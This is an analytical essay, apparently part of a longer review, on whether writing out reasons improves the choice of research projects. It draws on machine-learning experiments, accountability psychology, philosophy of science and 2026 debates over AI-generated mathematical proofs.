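Machine-learning researchers began to test similar ideas on neural networks in the late 2010s. Their experiments can distinguish between the effects of having learned from explanations and having to base a decision on one, which is hard to do in people.

Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017), in *Learning with Latent Language*, trained a model on thousands of picture puzzles that came with descriptions, such as "a blue shape near a yellow triangle". For a new puzzle, the model saw four pictures that shared some feature and had to judge whether a fifth had it too. It wrote several candidate descriptions, kept the one that best fitted the four pictures, and used it to judge the fifth. It was right 70% of the time, against 64% for the best model that didn't use language and 50% for guessing. In another test, the model saw five words altered by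 the same rule and had to apply it to a sixth. The version that wrote the rule down got 76% right, against 62% for the best version without language.

The descriptions didn't have to be correct to help. In the picture puzzles they rarely matched the true rule, and the model did only somewhat better, at 78%, when given the true rule. A description that mentioned a circle could be enough if the true rule involved a circle and something else. As with the bound on rules of limited length, much of the benefit probably came from choosing from a restricted set of sensible rules.

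Andreas and colleagues concluded that making decisions through language was important, because a model that used descriptions only as an extra training signal did no better than one without them. Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019), in *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*, came to the opposite conclusion. They attributed the earlier failure to a design flaw: only one of the network's two image-processing parts learned from the descriptions, and the other overfitted. In their version, the whole image-processing part learned to predict descriptions during training, and the model then made its decisions without generating any text. They compared it with the 2017 method on the picture puzzles and on photographs of birds, where the model was given one picture of each of five species and had to identify the species in a new picture.

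| Use of language | Picture puzzles, % correct | Birds, % correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60.6 | 58.0 |
| In training and in the decision | 66.6 | 54.0 |
| In training only | 67.3 | 61.2 |

Having to decide through language made little difference on the puzzles. On the birds, learning from descriptions helped the model, but having to decide through a description made it worse than a model that had never seen any language. Mu and colleagues note that some of the bird descriptions it wrote were false, which is not surprising since it had learned from only 20 descriptions per species. The puzzles came from a small artificial world in which a short phrase can state the whole rule. Telling two similar birds apart may depend on details that a short description leaves out, and research projects seem more like the birds in this respect.

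If people are similar, a laboratory could benefit from having its researchers write and discuss explanations of past projects, but lose some of that benefit by requiring them to base each new decision on a written reason. The self-explanation experiments are consistent with this, since the students had to explain while learning, not while taking the test.

A learner can also use explanations to decide which of several equally good predictors to rely on. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) trained agents (programs that act in a simulated room and learn from rewards) to find the odd one out among four objects. During training, some agents also had to predict a short sentence explaining which features made an object the right or wrong choice. In a three-dimensional room, these agents learned to choose correctly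 more than 90% of the time, while agents without explanations stayed near chance.

In another of their experiments, the correct object during training always stood out in colour, shape and texture at once, so agents couldn't tell from the rewards which feature mattered. In the test, one object stood out in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by colour, the simplest feature. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose by shape more than 85% of the time, and the same procedure worked for texture. As in the bird experiment, the agents didn't need explanations during the test. Learning to predict explanations also worked better than receiving them as input.

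Records of past research are full of correlations like this. If all the successful projects that a judge learns from had many potential users and also came from large laboratories, she can't tell from the outcomes which of the two mattered, but she could from a good explanation. The explanations in this experiment, though, came from a program that the researchers had written to name a particular feature. The agents followed whichever feature it named, so a program that named the wrong one would have misled them. When the laboratory head writes her own explanations, nobody gives her the right answer, and she may well choose the easiest feature, as the agents without explanations did.

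### Recent models that predict from a summary

Modern language models write far better descriptions than the models of 2017 and 2019, so they should lose less accuracy when they base decisions on those descriptions. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* predicted students' answers from a short summary of their records, with accuracy typically within 2% of that from the full records, and often higher. The gap shrank as the summaries were allowed to be longer. This suggests that the length limit mainly removed useful information. If it had mainly prevented overfitting, a tighter limit should have helped.

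Who wrote the summary also mattered. Accuracy was 5–10% higher when a strong model wrote and weaker models predicted than when the strong model predicted. Deciding what to include in the summary seems to be harder than using it. If the same is true of research, even a clever funder can do little to make up for important omissions in a rationale.

*TimeSRL* (2026) uses a similar method to predict mental health from records of people's behaviour over time. A language model summarises the record in words, then predicts from the summary alone. This restriction is meant to make the model reason about behaviour instead of memorising numerical shortcuts. The same model does both steps, so the reward for a correct prediction also affects how it writes its summaries. Summaries that leave out important context or overemphasise an isolated oddity tend to receive less reward. But summaries could still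 contain the numerical shortcuts, because the reward favours any wording that leads to the right prediction.

The loss was small in the student experiment and much larger for the bird classifier that had to rely on 22 yes/no concepts. Free text can include whatever matters in a particular case, which a fixed list can't. But a student's record consists of questions and answers, which are easy to summarise in words. The promise of a research idea may be harder to summarise, in which case the loss would be larger.

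### Which case research resembles

Suppose the rule "prefer the project that more people will use" picks the better project 80% of the time. Whether a judge should stick to it depends on why it fails the other 20% of the time.

The exceptions to the rule may be due to chance, such as a key researcher leaving or a rival group publishing first. If so, no judge can be right more than 80% of the time. A judge who departs from the rule in a fifth of her choices, without being able to tell where it fails, will be right only 68% of the time. Explaining her choices would help here, because it would keep her from reading meaning into chance events.

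Or the exceptions may have a cause that she could put into words. A judge who has learned to prefer new methods would count Open3D as an exception, but other widely used tools have succeeded in the same way. The rule "a new method or a tool that many people need" covers both the new methods and the tools. Similarly, in the robot experiments, the foot rule accounted for the two robots that didn't fit the body rule, and explaining helped people find the foot rule.

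Having to give reasons does harm when a rule has real exceptions that no general statement covers. An experienced judge might recognise half of these exceptions on sight without being able to say how. If she raised no false alarms, she would be right 90% of the time. Having to give reasons would push her back towards the 80% she would get by always following the rule.

Research probably contains all three kinds of exception, and a record of past outcomes doesn't show which is most common, because in each case the simple rule is right 80% of the time. Chance must account for many of the exceptions, because research outcomes are so noisy, and this favours explaining for ordinary choices between similar projects. Explaining is riskier for unusual projects, which existing generalizations are least likely to fit. Researchers may also already rely too much on broad patterns. Peters and colleagues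 argue that scientists overgeneralize by default, and that this has contributed to the replication crisis, in which many published findings failed to hold up when other researchers repeated the work. Their argument concerns the conclusions scientists draw from data, but the same habit could affect what a laboratory head concludes from her past projects.

The laboratory head can reduce the risk by choosing carefully which projects to explain. In the second robot experiment, some participants explained two robots that fitted the body rule and others explained the two that broke it. Those who explained the exceptions classified new robots more accurately, although their advantage on other measures was less certain. She would probably learn more from explaining why a project with few potential users succeeded than from explaining another success that fitted her rule.

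## How writing out reasons exposes mistakes

Explaining past projects may help a researcher learn general lessons. Writing out her reasons for a choice she hasn't made yet can also show her that the choice rests on a mistake. She may find that she can't fill in a step of her argument, or that it contradicts an argument she relied on last year. Or a colleague may read it and notice a false claim. A bare verdict like "PU-Net" gives them little to check. But critics can also talk her out of good choices, so whether writing out her reasons improves her accuracy depends on how often the critics are right.

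### Gaps that the writer finds

People tend to overestimate how deeply they understand how things work, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated it in 2002. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings were lower. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. Later studies found the illusion in experts as well as novices.

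The case for a research idea usually includes a claim about a mechanism, so researchers are probably prone to the same illusion. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that we should take this possibility seriously for scientific thinking in general. Suppose the laboratory head favours PU-Net because she expects denser point clouds to help robots recognise objects. When she tries to write down how, she realises that the network infers the extra points from those the robot already has, and that she can't say why the extra points would help a recognition program. She may still be right, but now she knows what to look up or test before she commits any staff.

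Whether she finds the gap depends on what she has to write. *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* reports that people became less sure they understood a policy, and more moderate about it, when they had to explain in detail how it would work. Listing reasons for their preference didn't have these effects, but many requests for a rationale call for that kind of list. If a funder asks why PU-Net is the better project, she can write that the method is new, the team is strong and the field is growing, and never notice that she doesn't know how the result would help anyone. She would be more likely to notice if the funder asked what has to happen between the finished code and a robot that works better.

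It's also unclear whether explaining something exposes specific mistakes. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) had 240 people rate their understanding of six devices, explain one of them and then rate all six again. Ratings fell for the device they had explained, but also for devices they hadn't. Ratings of unexplained things also fell in two further experiments, which included a comparison group who explained nothing. For example, people who had tried to explain a zipper reported knowing less about how snow forms. So part of the drop may be a general loss of confidence, not the discovery of a particular hole in an argument. A laboratory head who becomes equally less sure about PU-Net and Open3D has no reason to change her choice.

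General humility may still help if it makes her listen. In earlier work, Meyers and colleagues had people try to explain either an economic issue or how a helicopter takes off, then told them what either professional economists or members of the public thought about the economic issue. People who had tried to explain either one revised their opinions more towards the economists than towards the public.

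### Conflicts with earlier judgments

Verdicts on different projects rarely contradict each other, but the reasons for them can. If the laboratory head turned down a software library last year and wants to approve a labelling tool this year, the two decisions don't conflict on their face. Suppose, though, that she wrote last year that the library "could not show an improvement on any benchmark", and the labelling tool can't show one either. She must now accept that she was wrong last year, that she is wrong this year, or that the two projects differ in some way she hasn't written down.

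*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, by Tetlock and Mellers, lists the official 2007 standards for US intelligence analysts, which include a similar check. Analysts are expected to be consistent over time or to point out and explain any change. They can only do this if someone has kept the earlier reasoning.

A contradiction between two of the laboratory head's judgments shows that something is wrong, but not what. Finding it helps her only if she can choose which judgment to give up better than chance. She might instead invent a distinction to save both, or keep a bad principle because changing her mind would require an explanation. She can also be wrong every time without contradicting herself. If she always preferred the project with the shorter title, for example, her records would never show a conflict. Looking for contradictions is therefore probably a weaker check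 than having someone else read her reasons, although it takes much less effort.

### False premises that a reader spots

A well-known case of readers catching a false premise comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a large project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. According to Caruana, Lou and colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of patients, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each of the patient's features. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. A third kind of model was less accurate than the networks but consisted of readable rules, one of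 which was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers asked the doctors at the next project meeting about the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care was so effective that these patients died less often than others. The rule described the records correctly, but it was wrong to assume that a low death rate meant a patient didn't need the hospital. A hospital that acted on that assumption would have withheld the care that had kept the death rate low.

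Accuracy tests would not have exposed the problem, because the test patients came from the same records, in which asthmatics had also received intensive care. A model that had learned the asthma rule would have scored better on those tests. To find the problem, someone had to read the rule and know something about asthma that wasn't in the data.

The team decided against using the neural networks on patients. They knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might have received unusually aggressive treatment too, and a network might have learned from this that pregnancy was protective. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could simply change its weight for asthma.

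In this case, choosing a readable model later stopped meaning a loss of accuracy. Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the old datasets with a newer kind of model that adds up a separate curve for each of 46 features, plus ten terms for pairs of features. A doctor can look at each curve and redraw it. On 4,352 patients it had not been trained on, the model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a much less readable method. The model again gave lower risks to patients with asthma, and also to those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these last two groups had also received earlier and more aggressive care, but they wanted to investigate further before editing those terms. A curve that looks suspicious isn't necessarily wrong, and a doctor who deleted every surprising one would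 probably delete some that were right.

A model trained on outcomes to judge research could easily make the asthma mistake. Suppose a laboratory always puts its best engineer on the projects with the messiest data, and those projects tend to succeed. A model trained on the laboratory's records would learn to treat messy data as a good sign. Nobody would notice if the model gave only scores, but anyone who knew about the engineer would object if it gave messy data as a reason.

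The comparison has limits, though. The curves in the pneumonia model are the calculation itself, while a paragraph from a person or a language model may leave out whatever drove the choice. The doctors also knew a great deal about asthma that the model lacked, whereas people who read a research rationale often know little more than its writer about what will succeed.

### What happened when safety researchers compared reasons

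The discussion stage of TASTE gives some idea of what researchers find when they question each other's judgments. Baig and colleagues recruited researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. For each of 45 research questions, four of them separately scored three proposals written by a language model, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They had an hour for every five questions.

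Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, whom she hadn't talked to about those proposals.

| Confidence in the judgment | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

The drop among less confident judgments may occur because an unsure researcher adopts her partner's view, including its quirks, and so moves away from the other pair's view.

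The rise from 59% to 68% is uncertain because it rests on only roughly 60 to 75 comparisons at each stage. Even if the comparisons were independent, the standard error on the difference would be about 8 points, nearly as large as the difference. Researchers could also revise their confidence, so the strongly confident judgments after the discussion were not necessarily the same ones as before. More than half of the later comparisons came from one researcher, who agreed with the other pair on 59% of all her initial judgments and only 62% of her strongly confident judgments after discussion.

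Baig and colleagues tested whether discussion helped only because averaging two people's judgments reduces noise. They took the judgments that researchers had held with strong confidence before the discussion and averaged their scores with their partners' initial scores. Agreement with the other pair was 57%, no better than the 59% without averaging and lower than the 68% after discussion. This suggests that the researchers learned something from each other's reasons that wasn't in the scores, although the averaged figure rests on only 44 comparisons. Rereading the proposals might also have helped, and the study had no group that only reread them.

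The transcripts give a better idea of what reasons can expose. Baig and colleagues used a language model to summarise 129 disagreements and sort them by main cause:

| Main cause of the disagreement | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique will generalize | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
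| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

A colleague can correct a misreading in seconds by pointing to the sentence, and can name a paper that someone didn't know about. Misreadings and unfamiliar papers cause about a quarter of the disagreements, and they are the clearest examples of mistakes that surface only when people explain their preferences. Different expectations about a technique are harder to settle, because nobody knows who is right until someone runs the experiment. Different values may involve no mistake. In one discussion, a researcher preferred a simple project that checked whether attempts to bypass a model's safeguards leave detectable traces. She thought it was a sensible first step, while her partner thought it lacked novelty. They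 understood each other, but their rankings barely changed.

Higher agreement also doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy. If two judges are each right with probability p and make their errors independently, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 68% would then be consistent with each being right 80% of the time or each being right 20% of the time. If their errors aren't independent, because both like the same fashionable method, they could agree 68% of the time and still do no better than chance. TASTE has no outcomes with which to distinguish these cases.

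### When having to answer to someone helps

Psychologists call having to justify oneself "accountability" and have studied its effects. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. Tetlock and Mellers list experiments in which accountable people gave better-calibrated probabilities and paid more attention to evidence against their views. In other experiments, accountable people put more money into failing projects or accepted plausible but wrong arguments.

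Philip Tetlock said in an interview with Beck (2017), *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. He said it helps only when people expect, before they decide, that they will answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know. They must feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. It also helps if they believe the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy.

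Each condition rules out an easier way to cope with having to explain a judgment. If the laboratory head knows that her funder likes neural networks, she can adopt the same view without thinking much about it. Tetlock says that such shifts can be unconscious, and that people sometimes return to their earlier view once the audience has gone. If she has already announced her choice, she will put her effort into justifying it, which tends to make her view more extreme. If she thinks the audience has no right to influence her, she may resist or stop trying. When none of these responses is available, her best option is to work out what a reasonable critic might say and check whether the criticism would be valid.

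The TASTE discussions only partly met this standard. The researchers answered to informed colleagues, but they had already recorded their scores and could hear what their partners thought. To get the benefits, a laboratory could ask for a written rationale before any decision and give it to a reader who hasn't revealed a preference.

What people have to answer for also matters. An evaluator judges how someone reached a decision under process accountability, and only how the decision turned out under outcome accountability. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared the two in a ten-month tournament with up to 137 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The forecasters in the main comparison all took the same 90-minute training course, and the researchers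 then randomly assigned them to a form of accountability.

The process group got a score for good forecasting practice. Half of it came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from ratings of their written justifications. On average, about 11 other trained forecasters rated each justification for usefulness and good use of the training. The outcome group got only accuracy scores, and a hybrid group got both scores, weighted equally.

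Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. It runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst. A 75% forecast for an event that then happened would score 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, and always answering 50% on yes/no questions would score 0.5. The outcome group's averaged forecasts scored 0.28, the hybrid group's 0.30 and the process group's 0.33. A group with no accountability scored 0.41, but the researchers hadn't assigned its members at random, so that comparison is less reliable.

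In this experiment, people forecast better when their score depended on being right than when it depended on how others judged their reasoning. This doesn't show that writing out reasons makes forecasts worse, because forecasters in the outcome group could write justifications too. Part of the gap may come from feedback, since accuracy scores arrived about three times a month and process scores only once. Chang and colleagues had expected process accountability to hold people back in the long run, because those who have to show good practice tend to stick to standard methods.

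Research projects take much longer to resolve than most of the tournament questions, so a laboratory can't rely on outcomes alone. It could come closer to the hybrid by scoring the rationale along with predictions it can check soon, such as whether a pilot experiment will work by March.

### When criticism improves a choice

Suppose the laboratory head chooses between two projects and is right with probability p. Critics then read her rationale and can reverse her choice. Call the share of her wrong choices that they reverse the catch rate, c, and the share of her right choices that they reverse the false-alarm rate, f. Her right choices survive with probability 1 − f, and her wrong ones become right with probability c, so

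accuracy after criticism = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

This is higher than p only if the critics fix more errors than they create, that is, if (1 − p)c > pf. Rearranged, the condition is

c / f > p / (1 − p)

The table shows what this requires, and what would happen with critics who catch 40% of errors and wrongly reverse 15% of correct choices.

| Accuracy before criticism | c / f must exceed | Accuracy after these critics |
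| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 62.5% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 67% |
| 70% | 2.3 | 71.5% |
| 80% | 4 | 76% |
| 90% | 9 | 80.5% |

These critics help anyone who is right less than about 73% of the time and harm anyone better. A judge who is right 90% of the time makes ten errors in 100 choices. The critics fix four of those but spoil 13 or 14 of her 90 good choices. So a review process that helps new researchers could make an excellent researcher's choices worse. Research judgment is hard, so most judges are probably in the range where decent critics help. The experts who predicted experimental results for Wen and colleagues were right about half the time, and at that level critics help if they object to errors even slightly more often than to correct choices.

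A written rationale can let a critic improve a judge's decisions even when he is not the better judge. Without one, he can only compare her verdict with his own. If he is right with probability q, independently of her, and always gets his way, then c = q and f = 1 − q, and the formula's condition reduces to q > p, so he has to be right more often than she is. With a rationale, he can check her reasons. Suppose he reverses her only when he can point to a misreading or to earlier work that has already done the project, and so catches 10% of her errors and spoils 1% of her correct choices. The ratio c/f is then 10, which is enough to help even if she is right 90% of the time, although her accuracy would rise only to 90.1%. If she is right 60% of the time, it would rise to 63.4%.

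Letting the judge keep the final say can improve the ratio further. If critics object to 60% of her errors and 40% of her correct choices, the ratio is only 1.5. If she then accepts two thirds of the justified objections and a quarter of the mistaken ones, the catch rate falls to 40% and the false-alarm rate to 10%, which raises the ratio to 4. This works only if she can tell good objections from bad ones, and criticism has no effect if she defends everything she has written.

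Asking critics to be tougher may not help. Tetlock and Mellers point out that pressure on analysts can change how much evidence they demand before raising an alarm without making them better at telling real threats from harmless signals. If the critics in the table respond to such pressure by catching 60% of errors and reversing 40% of correct choices, a judge who was right 60% of the time before their criticism will still be right 60% of the time after it.

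This calculation assumes that every error does equal harm. If reversing a correct choice loses L on average and fixing an error gains G, the required ratio becomes (p / (1 − p)) × (L / G). At 60% accuracy, if L is three times G, the critics would need a ratio of 4.5 instead of 1.5. L could be that much larger if they tended to reverse her correct choices on the few projects that matter most.

A laboratory would have trouble measuring how often its critics correct a bad choice compared with how often they overturn a good one, because it rarely learns what would have happened to the project it turned down. It could get a rough estimate by recording a researcher's first choice and the critics' objection, and then running small versions of both the first choice and the alternative in a few cases where both are easy to test.

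## Why science depends on ideas that can be passed on

Critics can improve a choice before any work begins, but much of a good choice's value comes later, from people who had no part in it. A laboratory that builds a software library such as Open3D can use it for its own work, but gains more when others use it, extend it and fix its faults. Anyone can run a program without knowing how it works, but a researcher who wants to apply a method to a new problem, adapt it to different conditions or find out why it failed needs the idea behind it. Someone must be able to state that idea or show it to her. On this argument, explaining a result makes it more valuable.

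A result is worth more when other people understand it well enough to use it, but that doesn't show that explaining a choice makes the choice more accurate. Suppose the better of two projects would succeed and the worse one would produce nothing. A success is worth 1 to the laboratory, plus 4 through other people's work if they understand it, or plus 1 if they don't. A judge who is right 70% of the time but leaves her results unexplained produces an average value of 0.7 × (1 + 1) = 1.4 per choice. A judge who is right only 60% of the time but explains her results produces 0.6 × (1 + 4) = 3, so she is more valuable despite being less accurate. But the first judge could produce 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 by choosing on a hunch and explaining the result afterwards, so the value of explained results is no reason to make her explain her choices.

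### Public criticism and good explanations

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that science owes its objectivity to public criticism, not to the impartiality of individual scientists. He imagined a Robinson Crusoe who builds laboratories on his island and writes papers that happen to match what scientists now accept. Popper thought this work still lacked something essential, because Crusoe had nobody to check his results, correct his prejudices or make him explain his work clearly. He also imagined a clairvoyant who writes a book years before a great scientist produces the same one. The book may be entirely correct, but competent readers at the time would find it partly unintelligible and partly fantastic. Popper called such work "revealed science".

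Crusoe and the clairvoyant are assumed to be right, so neither example shows that critics would have helped them choose better. Most researchers are wrong fairly often, and good enough critics can make them more accurate. But Popper wanted scientists to expose their theories to criticism, not to justify how they had thought of them. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), he held that there is no logical method of having new ideas.

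In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that a good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for what it is meant to explain. In Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad that her daughter must spend part of each year in the underworld. A storyteller could replace the sadness with anger, or Demeter with another god, and the myth would account for winter just as well. The explanation that the Earth's axis is tilted can't be changed this way and still account for the seasons. It implies, for example, that the southern hemisphere has summer during the northern winter.

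In some mathematical problems, we can count how many variations would fit. In *AI Discovery in Combinatorics*, Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues (2026) collected 29 open problems that ask for a simple rule behind a set of numbers. Their illustration uses paths that run up and to the right across an n-by-n grid without going below the diagonal. For n = 3 there are five such paths, and a polynomial from algebra, 1 + 2q + q² + q³, suggests that they fall into groups of one, two, one and one. There are 60 ways to sort the paths into groups of those sizes, and the equivalent count for n = 4 is more than 200 million. The accepted solution counts the whole squares between the path and the diagonal, and it works for every n without adjustment. According to Cainelli and colleagues, even a computer-checked proof that a rule gives the right numbers would not be enough to show that it solves such a problem.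 They found no formal test for whether a rule is natural or arbitrary, though mathematicians can usually tell by looking.

Deutsch's standard also suggests a quick way to check a rationale for choosing one research project over another, which is to swap in the other project's name. If "new method, strong team, growing field" reads just as well after the swap, it gives no reason to prefer either project. This check would catch some empty rationales, but it doesn't show that judges with better rationales make better choices.

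In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), Deutsch imagined an oracle that predicts the result of any experiment but explains nothing. Given the design of a spaceship, it could predict that the ship would explode on take-off, but the engineers would still have to work out how to prevent it. Similarly, an outcome-trained judge with a perfect record could predict that PU-Net would disappoint, but the laboratory head would still have to work out what to change. The judge would still be extremely useful for choosing, since she could show it a thousand proposals and take the best. The example supports the view that explanations have value beyond accurate prediction, but it assumes that a predictor could be perfectly accurate without them.

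### Thurston's two fields

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in mathematics, described how his early work on foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, led other mathematicians to leave the subject. He had proved a run of strong theorems within a few years and published them in the usual dense style. Some mathematicians advised students to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning out" the subject. He thought plenty of good problems remained, but his papers presented his theorems without the way of thinking that had led to them, so newcomers found it hard to join in.

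When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more of his time teaching people how he thought. This left him less time to prove theorems, but the area flourished. He concluded that proofs are a means of helping people think more clearly about mathematics, and that mathematicians should measure their success by whether their work does this.

Thurston's story is good evidence that results are more valuable when people understand them, although it is one man's recollection of two fields that may have differed in other ways. It gives no reason to think that explaining his choices would have made them more accurate. He picked excellent problems in both periods, but other people could do more with his answers in one than in the other.

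### What scientists may keep to themselves

In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished how a thinker finds a theorem (the context of discovery) from how she presents it to the public (the context of justification). Only the justification has to stand up to logical scrutiny. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) recounts that Albert Einstein told the mathematician Jacques Hadamard that words did not seem to play any role in his thinking. Other physicists could still check Einstein's theories, because he published equations and arguments. If Reichenbach is right, scientists must be able to communicate their results, but they don't have to be able to communicate their hunches.

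Choosing a project doesn't fit neatly into either context. The philosopher Larry Laudan gave it its own, the context of pursuit, in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). Like a hunch, the choice comes before the evidence, but it also commits other people's time and money. Those people may need to know the reason for the choice in order to do their part well. An engineer on Open3D who knows that the aim is ease of use can decide between a faster function and a simpler one. If the laboratory head can say only that the project feels right, the engineer has to keep asking. The rationale improves how people carry out the project, whether or not it improved the choice.

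Michael Strevens, also a philosopher, gives a different argument for keeping hunches private. In *The Knowledge Machine* (2020), he says modern science depends on an "iron rule". In private, scientists may be moved by anything, including beauty, religion and ambition, but in their official arguments they may appeal only to empirical evidence. Strevens thinks the rule is in one sense unreasonable, because it tells scientists to leave out considerations they find relevant. But since they can win a dispute only by collecting more evidence, they do tedious work they would otherwise avoid. One of his examples is the race between Roger Guillemin and Andrew Schally, whose teams spent years processing the brains of vast numbers of sheep and pigs to find the structure of a single hormone.

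Strevens's iron rule works badly for choosing projects, because an experiment produces no evidence until someone runs it. A funder who accepted only empirical arguments would favour proposals with pilot data, which tend to be closest to finished work. Strevens's account therefore supports strict public standards for results while leaving researchers free to choose problems for reasons they would never publish.

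### Proofs without explanations

For most of the history of mathematics, people who found a proof usually learned something from it that they could teach others. By 2026, AI systems were producing major proofs. Proof assistants such as Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, could certify a proof that no person had followed.

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on a July 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) breaks the goal of solving problems into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to absorb and accept it, and working it into the standard theory that textbooks teach. Progress on one stage used to bring progress on the others, so mathematicians could use the number of solved problems as a rough measure of everything they cared about. AI has greatly accelerated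 the first two stages, and the measure no longer works as well. For instance, a public collection of problems posed by Paul Erdős already contained dozens of AI-generated proofs, and several of the people who submitted them had said they weren't qualified to check the proofs.

Tao proposes that researchers should publish a result only if they can show that they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. In his view, a proof that no human can explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it. *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, the Simons Foundation's report on his lecture, quotes him as saying that engineers and physicists use textbooks and won't dig through the latest papers.

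Tao also thinks that a proof can be too polished. Human authors tend to leave traces of what gave them trouble, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to tell where to slow down. Tao counts such traces among the main ways papers transmit tacit knowledge, though some of that knowledge may pass only through personal contact. He also wants authors to describe their false starts. This conflicts somewhat with the iron rule, which keeps a scientist's private route to a result out of the official argument. A paper could satisfy both by describing the false starts separately from the proof.

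On 11 September 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced an AI solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The solution filled 166 pages but contained little of the explanation that mathematicians normally provide, according to the Hindustan Times's *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*. The signatories called problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, as The Straits Times reports in *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. According to 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), they argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sign that someone had found a new idea, which others then simplified over years until students could learn it. They say that even a correct and original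 idea from an AI still needs mathematicians to develop it and connect it to the rest of the subject.

In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) objects that some mathematicians, including him, care mainly about solving problems and see understanding as a means to that. Even on this view, understanding is very important because it helps people solve the next problem.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, still allows authors to use AI, but every submission for 2027 must come with a video in which an author explains the work. The programme committee's reason, given in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), is that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

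Tao's talk and STOC's video both test whether someone can explain a finished result. Neither requires the author to say why she took up the problem, so someone who chose it on a hunch but later understood the proof would pass both. The debate is about what makes mathematics valuable, and the declaration's signatories do not claim that mathematicians who explain their choices pick better problems.

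### What two researchers added to an AI's algorithm

In October 2026, two computer scientists published an algorithm that an AI model had found, along with their interpretation of it (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026). *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* deals with two classic problems. 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the standard method takes about n² steps. APSP asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the standard method takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had not lowered either exponent, and many theorists assumed that nobody could.

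Researchers assumed that 3SUM has no fast solution and used that assumption to argue that other problems were hard too. They did this with reductions, which are recipes for turning a fast solution to one problem into a fast solution to another. If a fast solution to a new problem would give a fast solution to 3SUM, the new problem is probably hard as well. Over the years, researchers linked many problems this way.

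An Anthropic employee asked a version of Claude to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that relied on a related problem being hard. The model instead developed an algorithm that undermined that assumption, in a session of 16 million tokens with no human input. The exponent falls from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP.

The direct saving is tiny. Even for a list of a trillion numbers, n^0.0008 is only about 1.02, and the constant factors that this kind of analysis ignores are enormous. The result matters because a reduction devised to show that a problem is hard becomes an algorithm once somebody finds a fast solution. More than two dozen problems got faster algorithms at once, including versions of well-known problems in scheduling routes, packing items and comparing tree-shaped data. This was possible only because earlier researchers had published their reductions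 in a form that others could reuse for the opposite purpose.

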